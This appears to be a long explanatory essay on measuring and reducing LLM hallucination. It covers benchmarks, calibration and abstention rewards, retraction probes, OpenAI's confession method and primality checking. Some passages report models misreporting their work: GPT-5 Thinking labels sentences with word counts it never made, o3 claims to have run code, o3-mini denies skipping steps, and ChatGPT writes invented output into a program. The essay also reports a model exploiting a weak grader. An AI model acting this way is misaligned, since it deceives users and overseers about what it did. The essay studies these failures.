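Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions in *HALLUHARD* to stay hard for a model with web search, because older tests had become too easy. With search, GPT-5 in thinking mode answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of SimpleQA's items are thought to contain errors. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented subjects, the GPT-5 models have hallucination rates as low as about 1% even without search.

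HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second model plays the user, reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

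A judging system built on GPT-5-mini then splits the answers into single claims, searches the web and reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, and whether the source supports everything the claim attributes to it. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but according to that paper, the answers should not change over time.

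Programming answers rarely include citations, so the judge reads the whole answer and looks for packages, functions or settings that do not exist. If it finds even one, it marks the answer as hallucinated.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited fields and judged up to five claims per answer, which gave at most 1,500 claims per field for each model. They judged all 600 programming answers. The table shows hallucination rates, in percent, for four of the 17 configurations they tested.

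| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives about 30% for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search, which understates GPT-5.2's rate.

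The 60% figure for Opus 4.5 without search can include true claims that fail because the cited source does not contain them or the citation has a wrong year, so it is not the share of the model's writing that is false. The instruction to cite also leads a model without search to produce references from memory, which it might not otherwise have attempted. The average combines a percentage of claims in three fields with a percentage of whole answers in the fourth.

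### What web search improves

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, mostly by improving its results in research and medicine. Its rate in programming rose slightly with search, as did GPT-5.2's in law, but both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 had the lower average without search, but Opus 4.5 overtook it with search.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separate failure rates for the reference check and the content check. Under the judge instructions they print, a claim that fails the reference check automatically fails the content check too. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the content failure rate therefore gives, at least approximately, the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

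| Model (research questions) | Reference wrong or invented | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 45.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 70.5% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that content failures are far more common than reference failures. Part of that gap arises because they also count every failed reference as a content failure. Without search, Opus 4.5 got the reference wrong almost as often as it misreported a real source. With search, the conclusion clearly holds for both models. Search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references, but the share of its claims that misreport a real source barely changed.

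They suggest two reasons. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model may have cited a paper after seeing only its title or summary. GPT also cited research papers more often than Claude, which cited encyclopedic pages more often. If they are right, GPT-5.2 scored worse partly because it cited the kind of source many readers would prefer.

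A model can misreport a source even when it has the text. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, find that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the documents they receive. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model relevant documents along with the question.)

On a different benchmark, Google's FACTS, three models also scored higher with search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on the part that allows search. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The two parts are separate tests, so the differences don't isolate the effect of search. The scores also measure accuracy, which a model can lose by declining to answer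 as well as by hallucinating.

### Size, reasoning and later turns

Larger models in the same family hallucinated less on HalluHard. The average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. The one exception is medicine, where GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 both had rates of about 93%.

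Reasoning had a less consistent effect. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one.

Fan and colleagues think that more reasoning leads to longer answers, which contain more claims and so more chances of error. That would explain a larger number of false claims, but their hallucination rate is the share of judged claims that were false. Longer answers would raise that share only if the additional claims were less reliable than the others, which might happen if a model that writes more also goes into finer detail.

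In law, research and medicine, the rate rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, the effect that Sinha and colleagues produced by planting wrong totals in a conversation. As evidence, Fan's team counted how many of the wrong references in the first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. For Opus 4.5 it was 3.9%, or 10 of 256.

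Such low shares can't account for much of the rise. An old error may also lead to new ones without reappearing, but another possible explanation is the follow-up questions. The simulated user is told to ask something "specific and focused", and specific questions about a paper or a court case may require details that few web pages repeat. In programming, where the rate fell from turn to turn, Fan and colleagues themselves point to the questions becoming narrower. To separate the two explanations, they could correct the false claims in the first answer and then ask the same follow-up.

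Fan and colleagues also ran a test with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models hallucinated more about the real ones. They tended to decline when asked about "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an artwork that does not exist, but guessed more readily about works by little-known artists. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works leave enough of a trace in the training data to make the questions look answerable. This fits what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar.

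GPT-5.2 declined much more often in its thinking mode, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models declined less often in theirs. The effect of reasoning on abstention therefore seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

### Different rates from the same answers

AA-Omniscience measures what models know without search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, corrected others and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

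Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If C, I, P and N are the numbers of answers in these four groups, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (C − I) / (C + I + P + N),

hallucination rate = I / (I + P + N).

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which is the penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. It runs from −100 to 100, and is 0 for a model that never answers or that gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

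The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, rather than how often its answers are wrong. An example with two invented models, each asked 100 questions, shows how much this matters.

| Measure | Model A: 90 right, 9 wrong, 1 abstention | Model B: 60 right, 10 wrong, 30 abstentions |
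|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 9% | 10% |
| Wrong answers out of all attempts | 9.1% | 14.3% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 90% | 25% |
| Net score | 81 | 50 |

A user would get fewer false answers from model A, but its hallucination rate is more than three times as high. Model A could lower that rate by withholding correct answers. If it declined to answer 30 of the questions it now gets right, it would still give the same 9 false answers, but its rate would drop from 90% to 22.5%.

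HalluHard's rate is most similar to the one in the second row. It is the number of failed claims divided by the number of cited claims the model made, and the instructions for extracting claims leave out expressions of uncertainty. So even if the two benchmarks used the same questions, a rate of 30% on HalluHard and one of 4% on AA-Omniscience wouldn't show which model is more truthful.

### The newest models on AA-Omniscience

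Artificial Analysis' results page *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, as having the lowest hallucination rate, 4% when rounded. Gemini 4 Carbon is next at 11%, followed by Command A+ at 14%.

The three models with the best net scores all scored at least 46, and Argon is not among them. Given its hallucination rate, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In nearly all the remaining cases it gave a partial answer or none. Avoiding false answers in those cases is a real achievement, but the 4% does not mean that one in 25 of its answers was wrong.

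Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The published figures imply that, of every 100 questions, Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 68 right and 22 wrong. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is therefore about 69%, roughly six times Carbon's, even though it answered more questions correctly.

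Carbon is better than Fable 5.1 if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. Someone who checks every answer anyway may prefer Fable 5.1.

A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Monperrus tested what models would write about him, and Qwen3-235B showed an extreme form of this caution, replying that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. He accepts the statement as correct but counts the missing biography as a different kind of failure.

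The best models have improved a great deal in a year. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the leaders, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on version 1.1, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the rise to 54.

Artificial Analysis also includes both parts of the result in its overall ranking of models, weighting accuracy at 10% and the hallucination rate at 5%. A model can now lose places on a prominent leaderboard by guessing, which is the sort of change Kalai and colleagues asked for.

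### Where the two benchmarks disagree

HalluHard suggests that more capable models hallucinate less, whereas on AA-Omniscience the most accurate model has a high hallucination rate and a tiny model had the lowest. Most of this difference comes from how the two benchmarks define the rate. HalluHard requires long answers with sources, and a model that knows more makes fewer false claims in them. AA-Omniscience calculates the rate only over the questions a model fails to answer correctly. More knowledge leaves fewer of these questions, but the rate depends on how often the model answers them wrongly instead of declining to answer. Training can change how often a model declines without adding to its knowledge.

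The benchmarks also cover models from different periods. The newest models in Fan and colleagues' paper date from December 2025, so the 30% figure applies to Opus 4.5, not Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. AA-Omniscience covers those newer models, but without the search that many people's chatbots now use. A model that has learned to decline when it can't recall a fact may still misreport a document it has just found. Progress on AA-Omniscience therefore doesn't show that models have become less likely to cite a real source that doesn't support their claim, which is the most common failure on HalluHard with search.

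### How reliable the automatic graders are

A model grades the answers on both benchmarks. Fan and colleagues tested their grader on ten answers to research questions, from which two postgraduates had extracted about 120 claims. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content checks. The grader agreed with their shared verdict on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content checks. On 100 legal claims, a single annotator agreed with the grader on 94% of the references and 86% of the content checks. Two other automatic methods did worse on content, including one that uses only search-result snippets and so misses support deeper in a paper.

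Some of the judge's errors were pedantic. It rejected a real article because the citation gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, and it could not confirm the page numbers of a genuine court opinion. It also made the opposite error, accepting a general rule about puns in trademarks that a human reader could not find in the court opinion the model had cited.

Errors of this size can shift the rates noticeably. Suppose the judge misjudges 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones. If r is the true rate, the measured rate is

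0.88r + 0.12(1 − r) = 0.12 + 0.76r.

Opus 4.5's true rates on research questions would then be about 95% without search and 23% with it, compared with measured rates of 84.0% and 29.6%, so search would help more than the measured rates suggest. If most of the judge's errors are unfair rejections, both true rates would be lower than the measured ones. The sample is too small to show which case is closer to the truth, and it does not cover the separate judge for programming.

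Grading AA-Omniscience is easier, because the grader compares a short answer with a known one. The grader is GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that also grades OpenAI's other models. For a different test, Artificial Analysis uses three judges from three companies to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family. Such a bias would matter most in distinguishing incorrect answers from partial ones, because a partial answer does not count as a hallucination.

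### Arithmetic and contradictions

Neither benchmark would give much information about a model that calls 91 prime. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors from their definition of hallucination, giving "1+1=3" as an example. AA-Omniscience covers mathematics but is designed to measure recall, not calculation.

Both benchmarks also miss contradictions within an answer. HalluHard's judge compares each claim only with its source, not with the other claims. If an answer cited one real paper for a statement and another for its opposite, and each paper supported the claim it was cited for, both claims would pass. AA-Omniscience only checks whether an answer matches the known correct one. If a model listed the divisors of 91 as 1, 7, 13 and 91 and then concluded that 91 is prime, it would get the same grade as if it had answered only "prime".

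A false report of an action, such as o3's claim to have run SymPy, cannot be checked against a published source. HalluHard's programming judge would detect a function that does not exist, but not a false statement that the program had run without errors.

A test for contradictions would be easy to add to HalluHard, because its software already splits answers into single claims. A second model could compare those claims in pairs, as in the experiments of Mündler and colleagues, and would not need to search the web.

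## Training a model to say how sure it is

On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also about four times as many wrong ones, and someone reading a single answer can't tell whether it is right. If the model also stated an accurate probability that each answer was right, the reader would know which ones to check. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to do this, but training with a different reward can.

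### A reward for accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a probability q along with its answer and changed the reward to

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts.

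Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. The ordinary reward averages 0.3, whatever probability the model states. Under the new reward, an answer with q = 1 scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, for an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An answer with q = 0.3 scores 0.51 if right and −0.09 if wrong, for an average of 0.09.

In general, if p is the chance of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

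The second term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some similar rewards lack this second property. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, a model could get the maximum by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, can be exploited this way. A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, has the same weakness even when combined with the point for correctness. An answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would average 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31, while an answer sure to be wrong with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0.

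The new reward does not teach a model to abstain. Since p² is never negative, an answer with an honest probability earns at least 0 on average, however unlikely it is to be right. The user, or a program acting for the user, has to decide which probabilities are too low to rely on.

Like right-or-wrong grading, this method doesn't penalise false support for an answer, such as an invented factorisation, unless the grader checks the factors. If a model guessed "not prime" from a number's last digit, with a 72% chance of being right, and stated 72% confidence, it would score 0.52 on average, whether or not it invented a factorisation.

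### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question. These included both of the needed paragraphs in a third of the examples, one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a probability that the answer was correct.

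To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by stated probability. In each group, they found the gap between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The unfamiliar questions came from six other collections, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar questions: accuracy | Unfamiliar questions: calibration error |
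|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward scored as if it had given every answer a probability of 100%, which would produce a calibration error of 0.37 because 63% of its answers were right. Its stated probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this model had no training in stating probabilities before the researchers tested it. The untrained model had no such training either, but it was better calibrated on unfamiliar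 questions.

The pattern was similar when the researchers trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on mathematics was 72.9% with the ordinary reward and 72.7% with the new one, while calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar questions, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.9%.

An error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. The stated probabilities were off by more than 20 percentage points on average, and users need them most on unfamiliar questions. HotpotQA may also make calibration unusually easy to learn, because the model can often detect that a paragraph it needs is missing, a clue it doesn't have when it recalls a date wrongly.

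Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% would have a calibration error of 0, but its stated probabilities would be useless for choosing which answers to check. On HotpotQA, the stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.69. The probabilities that the ordinarily trained model assigned to the words of its answers had an AUC of 0.72, although they were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36. That model's word probabilities therefore contained information about its errors that its stated probabilities did not.

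Asking the model to analyze its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. It lowered the ordinarily trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

The researchers also checked for self-contradiction that appears only across separate runs. If a model gives different answers to a question that has one right answer, the probabilities it states for them should add up to no more than 1. It should not, for example, be 70% sure of each of two answers. On HotpotQA, the sums clustered around 1 after the new training. On unfamiliar questions they were still often above 1, though closer to it than with the ordinary reward.

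### How ordinary training discourages "I don't know"

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes models answer questions that have no answer. The researchers trained four open models on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

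They then used questions that cannot be answered. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says the numbers begin with 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that information, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. An ordinarily trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

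On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training. Shi and colleagues call this drop the "hallucination tax".

To reduce it, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of the training problems to be unanswerable, and used these for 10% of the training questions. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. Each cell in the table gives the result of ordinary training, then the result with the 10% mixture.

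| Model | Declined: unanswerable word problems | Declined: unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy: school problems | Accuracy: competition problems (AMC 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

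The mixture had a large effect on three models and little on the smallest, which did not learn to decline until 30% of the questions had no answer. Larger shares lowered accuracy on solvable problems more. When half of the questions had no answer, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on these problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the factual questions that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but their test can't show this. All the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every one would have scored 100%. Similarly, a test made up only of primes can't show whether a model recognises primes. The researchers measured accuracy on solvable mathematics problems but not on factual questions with known answers. Training may also have rewarded the model for declining some problems it could have solved, because about 13% of the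 sample of o3-mini's rewrites that the researchers checked by hand were not properly unanswerable.

Other work has also found a drop in abstention. *AgentAbstain*, a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, cites a finding that fine-tuning for reasoning worsens abstention by 24% (*AgentAbstain* (2026)). It is less clear whether such training also makes models less reliable about facts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources for a controlled comparison in which a single change improved a model's reasoning but reduced its factual reliability. They found none, but they say this leaves the question open rather than showing that there is no harm. In Damani's experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA barely changed accuracy on unfamiliar questions but worsened calibration. The evidence that such training makes models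 answer too readily and overstate their certainty is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them know less.

### Paying for abstention

A more direct remedy is to give the model a fixed reward for "I don't know", but small changes in that reward can have extreme effects. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests several values on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the 2-billion-parameter model Granite-3.3 almost never abstained. With a reward of 0.3, it abstained on every question.

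At the same reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of questions and answered 48.7% correctly, while its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. If the model answered every question before training, it got 67.5% right, so training removed about 19 right answers per 100 questions along with 22 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, its score per 100 questions rises only from 35 to 38. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the score rises from −30 to 18. The same training could therefore greatly improve a medical reference tool but be almost useless to someone who checks every answer anyway.

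The hallucination rate alone doesn't show this loss. Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and concludes that researchers should measure factual correctness separately from the share of questions answered. According to *KARL* (2026), methods that explicitly reward abstention reduce hallucinations but still make models refuse too often and lose accuracy.

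Models that search for information can go wrong in the same way. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of 0.05 for refusing led a model trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, refusing should be the better choice only on questions the model has less than a 5% chance of getting right. But early in training a model may get almost everything wrong, so refusing looks better on every question, and a model that always refuses never tries the questions it could learn to answer.

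Training can also fail when a model rarely says "I don't know", because a reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. In the medical study's tests on open-ended questions, the models said it so rarely at the start that there were too few instances to reward, and the training failed to reduce hallucinations.

### Passing a question on

Declining to answer a question does less harm if something else can answer it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger model. They first had each model try every problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. The model then earned 1 point when its decision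 matched this result and lost 1 point when it did not.

They compared this with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the correct decision. Models trained to copy the decision alone kept, on average, only 33.7% of their original problem-solving performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science, while models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it.

Reinforcement learning also improved Qwen3-4B's decisions in mathematics, raising the F1 score, averaged over the two decisions, from 0.51 to 0.80. Semantic entropy, which needed five full answers to each problem, reached 0.75. On a separate collection of mathematics problems, the trained model chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest. A model could do this by learning which problems are hard for models in general, so the researchers also tested two Qwen models on programming problems. Each model's decisions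 followed its own success rate more closely than they followed an unrelated model's.

In a test with real delegation, Qwen3-4B alone solved 69% of mathematics problems, and the much larger Qwen3-235B solved 86%. When the small model selected which problems to pass to the large one, the pair solved 80%, compared with 72% when the same number was passed on at random.

Results were weaker in science, where six models scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The mathematics standard is also generous, because a problem counts as solvable if the model solves it once in five attempts, though a user who asks only once may well get a wrong answer.

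### Taking a mistake back

Even a cautious model will sometimes write a false claim, so it also helps if the model can retract one. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied how often three open models retract wrong answers without being prompted. They asked the models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted in a separate session, for instance when asked where that politician was born. Zhang and colleagues had used the same kind of check on the factors GPT-4 gave.

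When the researchers let the models continue writing after these wrong answers, the models rarely retracted them. The highest retraction rate was 26%, and one model retracted only 1.5% of its wrong answers to questions about the children of celebrities. Of the answers the models did retract, between 77% and 99% were wrong.

A probe trained on other true and false answers predicted whether a model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When a model did not retract a wrong answer, its internal activity usually resembled its activity after a true one, even though it had the facts needed to reject the answer. Steering that activity towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of the answers in the test, including correct ones. Fine-tuning the models on examples of good retractions worked better, apparently by making this internal signal more accurate.

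*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used such internal signals to train Google's Gemma-3-12B. The model wrote long factual answers, and one set of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and a second set of probes graded its choice. These grading probes read the activity of the original model, not the one in training, so the model could not earn a reward by altering its activity. They were trained on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but cost about 90 times less than Gemini to run for each graded correction.

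The complete system, which chose the best of 32 attempted corrections each time, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims. Another 13 came from fixing the flagged claims. The remaining 35 came from placing the corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which led to fewer errors later in the answer.

That last figure suggests that early errors encourage later ones, but Sadi and colleagues found that replacing a wrong name with another wrong name worked about as well as supplying the right one. Part of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting the text. Much of the benefit also did not depend on the new training, since the original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and with corrections placed in its answers. A user who ran the trained model without the probes would get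 only the 10% improvement.

### Confessions

A model may also conceal a shortcut it has taken, as o3-mini did when it denied skipping steps. Punishing the model for admitting the shortcut would encourage further concealment. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method that avoids this by grading the admission separately from the answer.

After the model has answered, a system message prompts it to write a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model grades only the report, for honesty and completeness. This grade does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault in the report does not lower that reward.

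OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

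In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Taken literally, this is a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader, which the model learned to exploit. The model's answers became worse while their grades improved. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI explains this by assuming that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince a grader. The experiments were also small.

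Because the confession is rewarded separately from the answer, the model loses no reward by confessing, but the confession doesn't improve the answer either. The model can earn full reward for cheating well and full reward for admitting it. OpenAI therefore describes confessions as a way to monitor models, which exposes bad behaviour but does not prevent it. A developer could use them to find faults in training, or a program could withhold an answer when the confession reports a violation, though the model would have to write an extra report for each answer checked.

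Almost all missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. Confessions are therefore better suited to exposing invented actions and skipped steps than errors the model does not detect. A model that denies in every new chat that 3 divides 2457 would probably also report that its answer was correct.

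## Checking mathematical claims with code and formal proof

### A program that ChatGPT wrote but did not run

In March 2023, Mike Loukides multiplied two eight-digit primes, 99,999,787 and 99,999,821, and asked ChatGPT whether the product, 9,999,960,800,038,127, was prime. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but claimed that 29 divides the number (Loukides 2023, *Getting the Right Answer from ChatGPT*). That is impossible, because the number's only prime factors are the two he multiplied.

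ChatGPT also supplied a program for the Miller–Rabin test. This test computes powers of a chosen number, the base, and checks whether their remainders follow a pattern that every prime produces. A base that breaks the pattern, called a witness, proves that the number is composite without revealing a factor. After Loukides fixed some basic errors, the program looked correct, but it returned a witness rather than a divisor, and the witness was not 29.

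When Loukides asked ChatGPT to reconsider, it apologised and wrote a simpler program that tries possible factors one after another. This program was correct. It would have needed almost 100 million divisions for this number, which a computer can manage, but ChatGPT could not run it. ChatGPT still wrote an expected output into the code, giving the supposed prime factors as 193, 518401 and 3215031751.

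The last digits of these numbers multiply to 3, but the number ends in 7. Two of the three are not prime, since 518401 is 13 × 39877 and 3215031751 is 151 × 751 × 28351. The largest is well known to specialists as the smallest composite number that passes the Miller–Rabin test for all four of the bases 2, 3, 5 and 7. It appears in many explanations of the test, so ChatGPT may have reproduced it from one of them.

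### What changes when the model can run code

A model with a code tool can write a program that other software runs, and the output becomes part of the model's input. If the program factors a number, the model can then copy the factors instead of predicting them. The model does not have to do the arithmetic itself, but several other things can still go wrong.

The program may contain a mistake. For example, a program that tries every possible divisor below the square root, but not the square root itself, will call 9409 prime, although it is 97 × 97. Testing that program on 9677 would not reveal the mistake.

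A correct method can still fail because of how a computer stores numbers. JavaScript's ordinary number type stores whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³, or about 9.007 × 10¹⁵. Loukides's number is slightly larger, and in that range the format can store only even numbers. A JavaScript program would therefore test a neighbouring even number and report 2 as a factor. Python, which ChatGPT used, stores whole numbers exactly.

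The model may also misread a correct output, such as by presenting a witness as a divisor, or report a result without calling the tool, as o3 did when it had no tool to call. A user can rule out these two errors by running the program and reading its output directly.

### Two ways to check that 9677 is prime

One multiplication is enough to refute GPT-4's claim that 9677 is 13 × 745, but showing that 9677 is prime takes more work.

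The direct way to check whether 9677 is prime is trial division. Its square root is a little over 98, and there are 25 primes up to that point, from 2 to 97. Dividing 9677 by each of them in order leaves the remainders 1, 2, 2, 3, 8, 5, 4, 6, 17, 20, 5, 20, 1, 2, 42, 31, 1, 39, 29, 21, 41, 39, 49, 65 and 74. None of these is 0, so 9677 is prime.

Trial division is hopeless for a 100-digit number, because every two digits added to a number make its square root ten times larger. A primality certificate avoids the search by providing a short list of numbers from which anyone can verify that the number is prime. For 9677, the certificate can consist of the number 2 and the factorisation 9676 = 2² × 41 × 59. The checker divides 9676 by each of its prime factors and uses the results as exponents of 2.

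| Power of 2 | Where the exponent comes from | Remainder on division by 9677 |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁹⁶⁷⁶ | 9677 − 1 | 1 |
| 2⁴⁸³⁸ | 9676 ÷ 2 | 9676 |
| 2²³⁶ | 9676 ÷ 41 | 4319 |
| 2¹⁶⁴ | 9676 ÷ 59 | 8919 |

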